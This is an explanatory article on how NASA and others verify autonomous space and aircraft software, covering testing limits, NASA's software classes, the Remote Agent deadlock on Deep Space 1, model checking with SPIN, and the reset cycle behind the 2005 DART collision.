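# How NASA, the US military and the national laboratories assure autonomous systems before use

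## Why remote machines must act alone, and what it takes to trust them

Autonomous systems are machines that choose their own actions within limits that people have set. NASA uses them on spacecraft and planetary rovers, the US Air Force uses them on test aircraft, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories run experiments with them. In each setting, people sometimes cannot step in because the machine is too far away, out of contact or moving too fast. Engineers therefore have to judge the software in advance, often with no chance to try it where it will operate. They call this verification and validation, or V&V, and most of its methods date from when programmers wrote every rule by hand.

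On a typical spacecraft project, according to NASA (2021), design takes about 20 percent of the time, and planning and carrying out verification and validation (V&V) takes the other 80. The Inter-Agency GNC V&V Working Group's *Looking to the Future* (2024), a joint paper by specialists from NASA and several European agencies, makes the same point without the figures, so the 80 percent is probably best read as a rough impression.

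### Autonomy and automation

The 2021 article comes from the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, an office NASA founded after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to give projects independent technical advice. The article defines autonomy as "the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently of external control", whereas automation relies on preplanned instructions. A camera that takes a picture at a programmed time is automated, while a rover that picks its own way round a boulder is autonomous, even though many of its parts, such as the motor controllers, are automatic. NASA adds that a system can be autonomous without artificial intelligence, because it only has to direct itself, however simple its reasoning.

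*Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* is a June 2025 white paper from a task force of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society. It defines an autonomous system slightly more narrowly, as one that pursues its goals "within delegated and bounded authority", with little or no human intervention. The mention of bounded authority is useful because it directs attention to who set the bounds and how wide they are.

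AIAA also compares the layers of such a system to ranks in an army. The general chooses goals and divides up resources, the lieutenant plans a route, and the private carries out the movement. Engineers can grant authority at one layer and withhold it at another. For example, a rover may steer itself while people on Earth choose where it goes.

### What keeps people out of the loop

Distance is the plainest reason that nobody can drive a Mars rover from Earth in real time. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) reports that light delay, the time a radio signal takes to travel one way, ranges from roughly 4 to 24 minutes between Earth and Mars. An operator who spotted a hazard in a picture from the rover would be looking at a scene up to 24 minutes old, and the order to stop would take up to another 24 minutes to arrive.

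Contact is also intermittent. A spacecraft can exchange signals with Earth only when a large enough antenna faces it, and many missions share the same antennas. A rover on the far side of Mars has to wait for the planet to turn or for a relay orbiter to pass overhead. Even then, bandwidth is narrow, so people on the ground see only a small part of what the machine's sensors recorded. NASA lists delay, bandwidth and limited contact windows as the reasons future missions will need decisions more often than people on Earth can send them.

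About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. The hot, electrically charged gas around the Sun distorts radio signals, so NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks, because a garbled command could do more harm than sending none. During that time, the spacecraft follow instructions operators loaded beforehand.

Some events happen too fast for a person to respond, even at close range. A fighter aircraft in a steep dive may have a second or two before recovery becomes impossible, and a pilot who has blacked out cannot act in that time. AIAA lists systems that detect and respond to failures during operation faster than people can among the field's unmet needs. This problem does not depend on light delay, which is why work on aircraft and spacecraft overlaps as much as it does.

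### Fault protection, and the limits of stopping to wait

Spacecraft have long been allowed to respond to their own failures without waiting for the ground. The onboard software that does this, called fault protection, consists of monitors and responses. A monitor compares a reading, such as battery voltage, with a limit, and usually triggers a response only after several bad readings in a row, so that a single noisy value doesn't set it off. The response might switch to a backup unit, restart a computer or turn off equipment. If that doesn't clear the problem, the spacecraft enters safe mode, a minimal state in which it keeps its power, temperature and communications within limits and waits for instructions.

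Traditional fault protection is the oldest form of spacecraft autonomy, and a modest one. AIAA describes it as a set of predefined actions for predicted failures, which puts it close to automation. The software decides when to abandon the plan that people sent.

NASA's software engineering directive, NPR 7150.2D (NASA, 2022), lists twelve features that safety-critical or mission-critical software must have. The software must start in a known safe state and be able to return the system to one. It must detect accidental changes to its own memory and recover. It must respond to abnormal conditions quickly enough to prevent a hazard, and no single software event may trigger a hazard. An operator must take at least two independent actions to override a software function.

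All of this assumes that a safe state exists. A coasting spacecraft or a parked rover has one, but a lander under a parachute does not. A descent to the surface of Mars takes about seven minutes, and Mars is usually more than seven light-minutes away, so controllers typically learn that the descent has begun only after it has ended. Freezing the software halfway down would guarantee a crash. A spacecraft making a close approach to another object also lacks a safe state. If it shuts down its navigation, it keeps its speed and either misses the encounter or drifts towards whatever lies ahead.

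For such phases, engineers need designs that keep working through a failure, with spare sensors, alternative procedures or a second way of doing the same job. AIAA sees a significant gap here. Today's aerospace systems still rely on people to handle complicated failures that designers did not foresee. After an accident, the usual response is more pilot training or more requirements for the next design, neither of which helps a machine that has to handle a new situation on its own.

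### The kinds of evidence

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that the system does what the mission needs. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the software is required to cut the engines when a sensor in the landing legs registers contact. Software that meets this requirement could still crash the lander if the legs jolt the sensor as they unfold high above the ground. Investigators thought a false touchdown signal of this kind was the most likely cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Assurance is the broader term for the evidence and argument that justify trusting a system in a stated use. Engineers draw on several kinds of evidence, each of which can miss some problems.

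Most projects begin with testbeds, ground copies of the system on which engineers try the software. Engineers start with a simulation on an ordinary computer, move to the processor that will fly, then connect real sensors and motors, and may end with a full-scale copy of the vehicle. Each step adds something the simpler copy lacked, such as realistic timing or electrical noise. NASA requires projects to validate software on the actual platform or on a high-fidelity simulation, which typically has the same processor, timing, memory size and interfaces as the platform. But no testbed on Earth reproduces Martian gravity, air and terrain together, so part of the case for trusting the software always rests on models.

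Monte Carlo simulation means running a simulated mission many times with randomly varied conditions, such as wind, mass, sensor error and engine thrust. Engineers use the share of runs that end badly to estimate how often the real system would fail. The method finds combinations of conditions that cause failure and that no engineer would have thought to test, but it is limited to the conditions and physics built into the simulator. It is also slow when failures are rare. Specialists at a 2021 workshop held by NASA and European agencies listed more efficient Monte Carlo methods as a need.

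Formal methods use mathematics instead of sample tests to prove that a model of the software has some property, or to find a case in which it does not. NASA tried one such method, model checking, on an early autonomous spacecraft controller. Model checking searches every reachable state of a finite model. For systems that move continuously, engineers can use reachability analysis, which computes every state a vehicle could reach from a given start and checks whether any of them is dangerous. NASA lists reachability among the techniques that are ready for wider use once engineers have the training. These proofs cover only the model, so someone still has to show that the model matches the machine. AIAA observes that investment in formal methods and digital engineering has not substantially reduced the cost of verification so far.

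Run-time assurance moves part of the safety checking from before the flight to during it. A simple, trusted monitor overrides a less trusted controller before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs on the monitor, which is small, and prove much less about the controller. However, an overcautious monitor keeps interrupting a controller that is working safely.

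Independent review helps show whether the other evidence can be trusted. NASA calls this independent verification and validation (IV&V), and the organisation that does it must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. The reviewers choose their own methods, their managers do not answer to the project, and the project cannot cut their budget because of what they find. They are most likely to catch misread requirements, because a developer who misreads a requirement will often write a test that repeats the mistake.

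### Why testing alone falls short

Engineers need all of these because they cannot test every combination of conditions a spacecraft might face. If twenty independent yes-or-no conditions affect what it should do next, such as whether a heater is on, whether a star camera works, or whether the battery is above half charge, they can combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. At one minute per test, day and night, testing them all would take about two years. Thirty conditions would give more than a billion combinations and take more than two thousand years. These counts leave out the order in which things happen and quantities such as speed and temperature, which vary continuously.

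Testers can give up on covering everything and run the system for a long time under realistic conditions instead. Statistics then limits what they may conclude. Suppose that failures occur at random at a steady average rate of r per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is

exp(−rT).

Now look for the rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

exp(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T.

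If the true rate were higher than this, the testers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. T hours without a failure therefore give a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/T failures per hour. After a thousand failure-free hours, the testers still cannot rule out a rate of one failure every 333 hours. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 hours, they need 30,000 failure-free hours, or nearly three and a half years. Airliner designers aim for catastrophic failures rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that directly would take about 340,000 years.

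The same reasoning works for events that happen once, such as a landing. If n independent trials all succeed, the upper bound on the chance of failure is about 3/n. If 10,000 simulated landings all succeed, the upper bound is about 3 in 10,000, but it applies only to landings in the simulation.

The bound depends on the failure rate staying constant, failures occurring independently, and testers noticing every failure. The software must also stay the same, so strictly speaking testing must start over after each repair. Most importantly, the test conditions must occur in the same proportions as in real use, and nobody knows those proportions before a first visit to an unexplored place.

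AIAA raises a more basic doubt about whether probability suits software at all. A worn bearing fails at random, and engineers can measure the mean time between failures. A finished program, including most trained neural networks, always gives the same response to the same input, so chance enters only through the inputs it receives. This does not make the 3/T bound wrong, but the bound's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether the test conditions are representative of real use. If no test triggers a fault, the system will have a perfect record until it meets real conditions that do.

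### What NASA requires, by class of software

NASA sorts its software into six classes and varies its requirements by class. If software seems to fit two classes, the higher one applies. These rules are in Revision D of NPR 7150.2, which took effect on 8 March 2022 and runs until 8 March 2027.

| Class | What it covers | Examples | IV&V | Developer's process rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human-rated space systems | Life support, docking, launch abort | Required on major projects | Level 3 |
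| B | Robotic spacecraft; aircraft projects above $250 million | Rover navigation, fault protection | Required on major projects | Level 2 |
| C | Mission support, smaller aircraft, major research facilities | CubeSats, drones in public airspace, wind tunnels | Not by default | None |
| D | Research and engineering tools | Drones on tethers or indoors | Not by default | None |
| E | Exploration of design ideas | Early prototypes, file converters | Not by default | None |
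| F | Business and office computing | Payroll, public websites | Not by default | None |

The process rating comes from Capability Maturity Model Integration, an industry scale that grades how disciplined an organisation's development practices are. "Major projects" means NASA's Category 1 projects, which are its most expensive and important, and Category 2 projects that rank high on a separate scale of payload risk. A mission directorate can also select other projects for IV&V.

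Under NASA's software engineering handbook, the minimum set of rules for a piece of software depends on its class and on whether it is safety-critical. The directive's definition of "safety-critical" includes mission failure as well as injury, so software can qualify even with nobody on board. Class E software cannot be safety-critical, and a project that finds that its Class E software is must move it to a higher class.

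For safety-critical software in classes A to D, the directive requires modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding test standard that avoids the need to test every combination of conditions. Testers must show that changing each condition in a decision, while the others stay fixed, can change the outcome. A rule that releases a parachute if the speed and altitude are both low enough needs three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. A decision with n conditions needs as few as n + 1 tests, so twenty conditions can take 21 tests, whereas testing every combination would take about a million. This method catches many logic errors, but it can miss faults that arise when separate decisions interact, and it does not reveal whether the requirement itself is wrong. The directive also limits each safety-critical component to 15 independent paths, which keeps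 the code simple enough to test.

Projects can ask for relief from almost any of these rules. They must record the risk and their reasons, and a technical authority must sign off. NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance makes the final decision on any request to alter the IV&V requirement. Where the relief affects human safety, the people who will bear the risk, or their official representative, must formally agree to it.

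The directive bases the classes on how NASA will use the software, how critical the system is, how far people depend on it, how complex it is and how much money is at stake. It has no separate criterion for whether the software chooses its own actions, or for whether programmers wrote its rules or training produced them. A new kind of controller on a small satellite can therefore fall into class C, without mandatory independent review, while conventional software on a flagship mission gets full scrutiny. The classes seem a sensible way to ration effort by what NASA stands to lose, but they are a much weaker measure of how hard the software is to check.

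### What learned components add

A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on examples or in simulation, which makes several of the methods above less effective. For classes A to C, NASA requires projects to trace every software requirement forward to the design, code and tests, and back again. AIAA warns that this may be impossible inside an AI model, because thousands or millions of numerical weights jointly produce each output and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Coverage standards are also much less informative. A typical network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with few decision points in its code, so a handful of runs can execute all of the code and reveal very little about the network's behaviour.

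AIAA notes that a learned controller could also take a drastically different action in a slightly different situation. Engineers who test a conventional controller at two nearby points usually assume that it behaves sensibly between them, but they cannot assume this of a learned controller. The task force thinks engineers need another measure of risk to replace failure probability, but concedes that there may be no general replacement.

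Controllers that keep adapting in flight are even harder to assure. Engineers traditionally certify a control system by its gain and phase margins, which measure how much stronger or later its reactions could become before the vehicle starts to swing out of control. Those margins do not hold for uncertain systems that adapt as they run, according to the Inter-Agency GNC V&V Working Group, and no standard measure has replaced them. A controller that keeps learning after launch also no longer exactly matches the version that engineers checked.

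The remedies in the AIAA paper are mostly architectural. One is to have several independent systems vote, so that a learned component never decides alone. Another is to surround the component with run-time assurance. A third is to restrict its operating conditions, on the view that a less thoroughly assured system can be safe inside tight enough limits. The task force also wants certifiers to manage known risks instead of trying to prove safety, and to drop costly procedures that add little. This is the most contestable part of the paper, because the AIAA paper itself says that the safety gained from rigorous process is hard to measure, which makes it equally hard to know which procedures a project could drop without harm. The paper is expert opinion and reports no new trials.

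In the poster *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, Lin and Logsdon, two student interns at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, survey verification and validation methods. They argue that learned behaviour and the feedback between a system and its surroundings make complete specifications and exhaustive testing impractical. They add that good results for a model do not automatically carry over to the whole system. For example, an image classifier may score well on test pictures and still mislead the vehicle that steers by it, because each steering decision changes what the camera sees next. They propose layering formal methods, benchmarks, tests and run-time assurance, with the amount of evidence depending on how much authority the system has. They list trying the framework on real projects as a next step.

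## The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA first gave an artificial intelligence program control of a working spacecraft in May 1999. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had built the program, the Remote Agent, for Deep Space 1. NASA had launched the probe in October 1998 to try out twelve new technologies. Engineers wrote the Remote Agent's models and reasoning methods by hand, with no learned components, and tested it for more than a year. Even so, it stopped carrying out its plan less than 24 hours after it took control, because two of its processes were each waiting for the other.

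*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) puts the total cost at $8 million over about four years. NASA originally planned to make the Remote Agent part of the spacecraft's main flight software. In March 1997, the project adopted the flight software from Mars Pathfinder instead and reduced the Remote Agent to an experiment lasting at most six days. An experiment did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues point out in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

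### Goals instead of timed commands

Operators normally control a spacecraft with a sequence, a long list of commands with a time attached to each. They sent the Remote Agent goals instead. This flight had only two goals: spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position from pictures of asteroids, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Three components turned those goals into commands.

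The planner chose and scheduled the tasks. It used a model of the spacecraft that included operating rules, such as a ban on taking pictures while the engine was thrusting. Under another rule, thrusting required 2,416 watts, a steady direction, and an engine in standby immediately before and after. The planner started with the goals and added tasks until the plan satisfied every rule. If it reached a dead end, it undid a recent choice and tried another. A finished plan had 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to produce on the spacecraft's 20-megahertz processor, so the planner was too slow for anything urgent.

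The executive carried out the plan. It broke each task into commands, ran several tasks at once, and monitored the conditions each one depended on. If the camera lost power during a photography task, for example, the executive would try to switch it back on.

Livingstone, the diagnosis system, had a model of each component's normal and failed states. After every command, it predicted what the sensors should show. If they showed something else, it searched for the most likely combination of failures that would explain all the readings, then for the easiest way to recover. Suppose the executive sent a command to turn on the camera, but the switch sensor still read "off". Either the switch or its sensor could be at fault, and a reading from a separate current sensor could help show which. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares this to working out whether a car's warning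 light means engine trouble or a bad sensor. Livingstone also had an "unknown" state for each component, for failures that engineers had not described.

If none of Livingstone's repairs worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in standby and requested a new plan that did not use the broken part. Outside critical phases, a conventional spacecraft with a comparable fault would usually have to wait for people on the ground to fix it.

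The Remote Agent had limited authority. It commanded the ion engine, the camera, the spacecraft's orientation and some power switches, and could turn the spacecraft only in ways that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. The ordinary flight software still handled the detailed control of each device.

### The command that could shut it down

The ordinary flight software also included a small program, the Remote Agent manager, that relayed every message between the Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. A single command from either operators or the spacecraft's own fault protection could make the manager cut off those messages and shut the Remote Agent down. According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, this mechanism was important in persuading the Deep Space 1 project that operators could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

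The team set the Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly earlier than fault protection would, so that it had the first chance to fix a problem. If it took too long, fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault. The arrangement resembles run-time assurance, with fault protection as the trusted monitor.

The shutdown command also reduced what the testers had to show about safety. The team reasoned that, with it available, the Remote Agent could harm the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or radio bandwidth, or by sending a harmful command. To test the first danger, they made the Remote Agent run a script that used up those resources. For the second, specialists in each subsystem reviewed the commands from rehearsals of the planned flight, and software checked the commands against the operating rules. All of this relied on Deep Space 1 being in its cruise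 phase, when it could coast safely after a shutdown.

### Testing around a planned flight

On one of the most realistic testbeds, the team managed only ten tests in four weeks. They therefore started with nominal scenarios, meaning the flights they expected to carry out, and varied the goals, the timing of faults and the spacecraft's responses. They ran most of the variations on fast, simple testbeds and saved the realistic ones for the nominal scenarios and a few safety and timing checks. Bernard and colleagues give these totals for six months of formal testing by four half-time engineers:

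| Testbed | Equipment | Processor speed compared with the spacecraft's | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Ordinary computers | 35 times as fast | 269 of the planner, repeated for 6 releases |
| Babybed | Ordinary processor, simple simulator | 7 times as fast | More than 300, repeated for 6 releases |
| Papabed | Flight processor, the project's own simulators | Same | 10 |
| Hotbench | Flight processor, spare flight hardware | Same | 10, repeated for 2 releases |
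| Deep Space 1 testbed | Flight processor, spare flight hardware | Same | 2 |

The simple testbeds could also skip idle time, which let the team run a six-day scenario in less than an hour. Havelund and colleagues report that the team found and fixed 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months through work on these testbeds. Nayak and colleagues report more than 800 in six months, and Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports in two years, some of them requests or reminders. The three figures probably cover different things, but all three papers report that the simple testbeds exposed most of the problems.

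The method for choosing variations could not reliably catch problems that depended on three quantities at once. Testers listed the quantities that defined a scenario, such as the length of a turn, and made sure that every pair of values occurred together in at least one test. In early 1999, the team found cases in which the planner ran out of time before finding a plan. One depended on the combination of how long the engine took to start, how soon the next photography session began, and how long the spacecraft needed to turn to the first asteroid. The testers had also assumed that turns lasted at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour.

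By then it was too late to redo the whole test programme, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to restart after a failure. This could happen at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day flight. The engineers used their knowledge of the planner's model to identify 25 times at which the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. They found two more bugs, calculated that the planner would fail for about 0.5 percent of start times, and prepared a contingency procedure for that case.

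They also became reluctant to fix bugs. From January 1999, a review board had to approve every change. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. There was no longer time to retest a repaired program thoroughly, so the board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and avoid the conditions that triggered it during the flight.

The formal tests concentrated on the models of the spacecraft. The team expected those tests to also exercise the engines, the general-purpose code that reasoned about the models and ran the tasks. The bug that stopped the flight was in the executive's engine.

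### The flight in May 1999

The team originally planned a 12-hour trial, with a plan made on the ground and the ion engine off, followed by a six-day test. In March 1999, the project limited thrusting to about 12 hours and ruled out switching off the camera, so the team compressed the six-day test into two days. On 6 May, an unrelated problem put the spacecraft into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project then took back a week to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July, which left the Remote Agent only the week of 17 May. The team skipped the 12-hour trial to leave more time for the two-day test. Nayak and colleagues take the project's consent to skipping the trial as strong evidence of its confidence in the software, though they also say the immediate reason was a lack of time.

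The Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May, and confirmation reached the ground at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. The team soon grew worried because the planner was backtracking much more than it had in a rehearsal the day before. It still produced a correct plan, and engineers later traced the extra backtracking to a file of asteroid targets that did not match the copy on the ground. The team counted this as proof that the planner could handle last-minute changes, but nobody had noticed the mismatch between the testbed and the spacecraft before the flight.

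The Remote Agent then handled a simulated fault in which the camera's power switch was stuck on. It made a new plan, turned the spacecraft to photograph asteroids while out of contact with Earth, and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, some 20 hours into the run, operators realised that it had not shut the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy, and most of the Remote Agent was still running, but the plan had stopped advancing. The operators used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then ended the run. They estimated that the Remote Agent had met 70 percent of its objectives.

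The team found the cause by late that afternoon and wrote a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, they also designed and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. On Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but declined to send the patch, because the team had tested it too little and thought the problem was very unlikely to recur. The team prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if it did.

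The six-hour run took place on Friday 21 May. The Remote Agent never received a message confirming a change in the ion engine's state, so it stopped the engine's start-up sequence and from then on had a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The mistake did no harm. Space Daily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* explains that the Remote Agent had already run the engine earlier in the week, so the tests did not depend on Friday's thrusting. According to JPL's *Autonomous Remote Agent*, the software responded correctly to all four simulated faults and met all of its objectives. The objectives were to demonstrate abilities such as making a plan on board and replanning after a failure. Meeting them showed that the Remote Agent could do these things, but gave little evidence of how often it would fail.

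### How the deadlock happened

The executive ran many threads, separate sequences of instructions that took turns on one processor. A scheduler switched between them at moments the programmers did not control. A thread with nothing to do slept until another thread signalled an event. Since a signal could wake only a thread that was asleep, each event also had a counter that went up with every signal. Before going to sleep, a thread compared the counter with the value it had last recorded, to check whether any signals had arrived while it was awake.

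Call the two threads A and B. A sleeps until event 1, which B signals. B sleeps until event 2, which A signals. On the flight, the sequence was essentially this:

1. A compares the counter for event 1 with its recorded value. They match, so there is nothing new and A is about to go to sleep.
2. Before it does, the scheduler switches to B. B signals event 1 and the counter goes up, but the signal wakes nobody because A is still awake.
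3. B goes to sleep until event 2.
4. The scheduler switches back to A, which continues from where it stopped. It has already compared the numbers and does not do so again, so it goes to sleep until event 1.

A will signal event 2 only after it wakes, and B will signal event 1 again only after it wakes, so both sleep forever, which programmers call a deadlock. Livingstone could not diagnose the deadlock because its models covered the spacecraft's hardware but not the executive's threads.

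The fix is to put the comparison and the start of sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt. B's signal must then come either before the comparison, so the counter shows it, or after A has gone to sleep, so it wakes A.

### What 300 clean hours could show

This deadlock had never occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level tests on JPL's flight system testbed. By the 3/T bound, 300 hours without a failure leave room, at 95 percent confidence, for a rate of up to 3/300, or 0.01 failures an hour. Over a 48-hour flight, the chance of at least one failure could then be as high as

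1 − exp(−0.01 × 48) = 1 − exp(−0.48) ≈ 0.38.

Even on the most favourable reading, the tests could not rule out a 38 percent chance of failure during the flight, so a failure should not have been very surprising.

But the bound applies only if the tests reproduce the conditions of the flight, and these tests did not. The deadlock occurred only if the computer switched between threads at a particular moment, and the timing of those switches varies with the operating system and whatever else the computer is doing. According to Havelund and colleagues, the testers had not anticipated the conditions under which it happened in flight. More hours on the same testbed would have lowered the calculated bound but might never have produced the deadlock. The two threads had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking.

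This also casts doubt on the decision to fly again without the patch. The team judged a second deadlock very unlikely because of its experience on the ground testbeds, but that experience had not led it to expect the first one. One failure in about 20 hours of flight suggests a rate of around 0.05 an hour, or a 26 percent chance of failure in six hours. This estimate is extremely rough because it rests on a single failure, but it is the only one based on flight conditions. The decision was still reasonable, because a second deadlock would have done little harm and an untested patch might have introduced a worse problem. The spacecraft had come through the first deadlock unharmed, and operators could shut the Remote Agent down.

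### The same error, two years earlier

Formal methods specialists at Ames had found this kind of error in the executive in April and May 1997, using SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. The user describes a program in SPIN's modelling language, PROMELA, as a set of processes that run side by side, and states a property that should always hold. SPIN tries every step that any process could take from the starting state, then does the same from each new state, keeping a record of the states it has visited. If it reaches a violation, it prints the steps that led there. SPIN therefore covers every order in which the steps could run, including a switch to another process between a comparison and the start of sleep, whereas an ordinary test covers only the order the scheduler happens to choose.

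The specialists modelled the part of the executive that managed locks. A task that needed the camera on, for example, would lock that condition so that no other task could turn the camera off. A background process compared the locks with the actual state of the spacecraft whenever either changed. The specialists checked that every task released its locks before it ended and that every task relying on a condition would stop if the condition failed.

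The specialists found five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth only wasted time by running some code twice. In one of the serious cases, the background process checked for new events, found none, and was about to go to sleep when a locked condition failed. It missed the signal and went to sleep, so the tasks that depended on that condition were not notified. They recommended putting the check and the start of sleep inside a critical section, which is also the remedy for the deadlock that occurred in flight.

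The team spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of the Remote Agent's Lisp code to a 500-line PROMELA model, and only about a week checking it. Each run of SPIN took 20 seconds or less and covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states. The executive's programmers said they would probably not have found the errors by other means.

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 finding did not prevent the failure in flight. The exercise was meant to evaluate model checking, and the specialists had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. Programmers also wrote the faulty code after the exercise had ended. These reasons explain why nobody ran SPIN on that code, but not why the finding did not become a rule for writing and reviewing new code. Reviewers do not need a model checker to look for a check followed by a sleep outside a critical section.

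Events after the flight support this. The Ames specialists asked for the source code and set out to find the fault over a weekend, without being told where it was. One group read through the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled the key part and by Sunday morning had a program that reproduced the deadlock. Pecheur's slides *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* say that verification had found the bug "two years ago". But members of both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997, and they had heard that the problem involved communication between two processes. The weekend therefore shows that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but it is weaker evidence that one would have found the fault in unfamiliar code.

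### Java PathFinder and the limits of model checking

The second group used Java PathFinder, a tool the Ames specialists had started developing after the 1997 exercise because translating programs by hand took so long. It converted programs written in a large subset of Java into PROMELA so that SPIN could check them. The specialists also tried it on a satellite file transfer protocol and a data protocol for space shuttle ground control. It was less useful for the Remote Agent, because someone still had to translate the Lisp into Java by hand.

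Besides translation, engineers have to deal with the number of possible states, which grows exponentially with the size of a program. Ten processes with ten states each can combine in up to ten billion ways, and a counter that can increase forever makes the number infinite. To make the model small enough to search, engineers have to leave things out, and they may leave out an error. In 1997, every error that SPIN found in the model was also in the Lisp program, but nobody proved that the model had kept all of the program's errors.

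To keep the weekend model finite, the specialists made its event counter run 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. After exactly three signals the count is unchanged, so a thread that compares counts will not detect them. The real counter did not behave this way, so this kind of simplification can introduce errors that the program does not have. The Ames team later built a tool that replaces counters with true-or-false statements, such as whether two counts are equal, and uses an automatic logic checker to make sure that the simpler program still allows everything the original could do. Users still have to choose useful statements, because poor ones produce a model too crude to settle the question.

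A model check that finds no errors is therefore only limited evidence that the software is correct. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, gives the example of a property that holds for a system of four components but fails for five. He considers model checking better for showing that a system is wrong than that it is right, and regards it as a complement to testing. SPIN also deals with the order of events but not their duration, so it cannot check, for example, whether a response arrives within 30 milliseconds. Tools that could handle time existed in 2000, but they did not yet work on systems of realistic size.

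The Remote Agent's planner was harder to check. Pecheur's group could check a model of a spacecraft for contradictions, and built a translator that let engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center do the same for a system designed to make rocket fuel on Mars. But a planner with a correct model and correct code can still fail to find a plan that exists, because its search takes shortcuts to save time. Pecheur thought model checking could not handle the model and the reasoning software together. He proposed running the real software in a simulator instead, with a test program that would systematically try different faults and thread timings, though only for a few typical missions.

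## The 2005 DART collision, a spacecraft no one could command

NASA launched the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, or DART, on 15 April 2005 to show that a spacecraft could find a satellite in orbit and manoeuvre close to it without help from the ground. (The DART that deliberately struck an asteroid in 2022 was a different mission.) The spacecraft collided with the satellite less than 11 hours into a planned 24-hour flight. Operators could not have stopped it, because DART could not receive commands.

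Most of this account comes from NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, a ten-page public summary from May 2006. According to the news article *NASA Releases Summary of DART Mission Mishap*, NASA withheld the 70-page investigation report because it contained sensitive material. NASA Watch, a site that comments on the agency, later pointed out that the full report had appeared online at the NASA Engineering and Safety Center.

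### The planned approach

Orbital Sciences Corporation built DART by joining a new front section to the fourth stage of its Pegasus rocket. DART's target was MUBLCOM, a satellite the company had launched in 1999 for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. MUBLCOM still worked, did not manoeuvre, and carried reflectors that DART could aim at.

From a distance, DART was to navigate by comparing readings from GPS receivers on both spacecraft. Closer in, it would switch to the Advanced Video Guidance Sensor, which bounced laser light off the reflectors. Between 500 and 200 metres, the sensor would give only the direction to MUBLCOM. Within 200 metres, it would also give the distance and MUBLCOM's orientation.

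DART was to stop about three kilometres behind MUBLCOM, then one kilometre behind it, and then carry out a series of close manoeuvres, including one to practise avoiding a collision. FlightGlobal reported in 2005 that DART was supposed to come within five metres. Afterwards it would move away, expel its remaining fuel, and enter an orbit from which it would soon fall back into the atmosphere.

The onboard software controlled when to fire the thrusters, change sensors, avoid a collision and end the mission, but it could change little of the plan itself. Much of the software architecture came from the Pegasus rocket and, according to NASA, consisted mainly of a timed sequence of fixed commands. That puts DART closer to automation than to autonomy, despite its name. Investigators found that the software could not adapt to unexpected inputs.

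### A reset every three minutes

Navigation software keeps a running estimate of a spacecraft's position and velocity. It calculates where the spacecraft should be, compares that with what the sensors measure, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement. A setting called the gain determines how far, so a higher gain gives the measurements more weight relative to the software's own estimate.

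On DART, the estimated and measured positions drifted so far apart that the software reset itself. It discarded the estimate and started again from the primary GPS receiver, whose velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so the new estimate also drifted from the measured positions until the software reset again. This happened about every three minutes throughout the mission, more than 200 times in all. Meanwhile, the thrusters kept firing to correct apparent errors in the flight path that were partly errors in the estimate.

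A simplified example shows how the gain could keep this cycle going. Suppose the software corrects its position once a second but never corrects its velocity. Let d be the gap in metres between the predicted and measured positions, K the gain, and b the distance in metres that the velocity error adds each second. Then

next d = (1 − K)d + b,

and the gap levels off at b/K. With b = 0.6 and K = 0.1, it levels off at 6 metres. With K = 0.01, it would level off at 60 metres. If the software resets whenever the gap reaches 30 metres, the higher gain never causes another reset, while the lower one causes a reset about every 70 seconds. Apart from the 0.6, these numbers are invented, but the investigators found the same pattern in DART's preflight test data. With the original, higher gain, the cycle would have stopped.

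Engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch. After most of the tests with real hardware, they found that one of the simulator's mathematical models lacked a unit conversion. After they corrected it, simulations suggested that a lower gain would improve the close approach. They did not adequately test the new setting on the flight hardware and software, which NASA attributes to pressure to keep the launch date.

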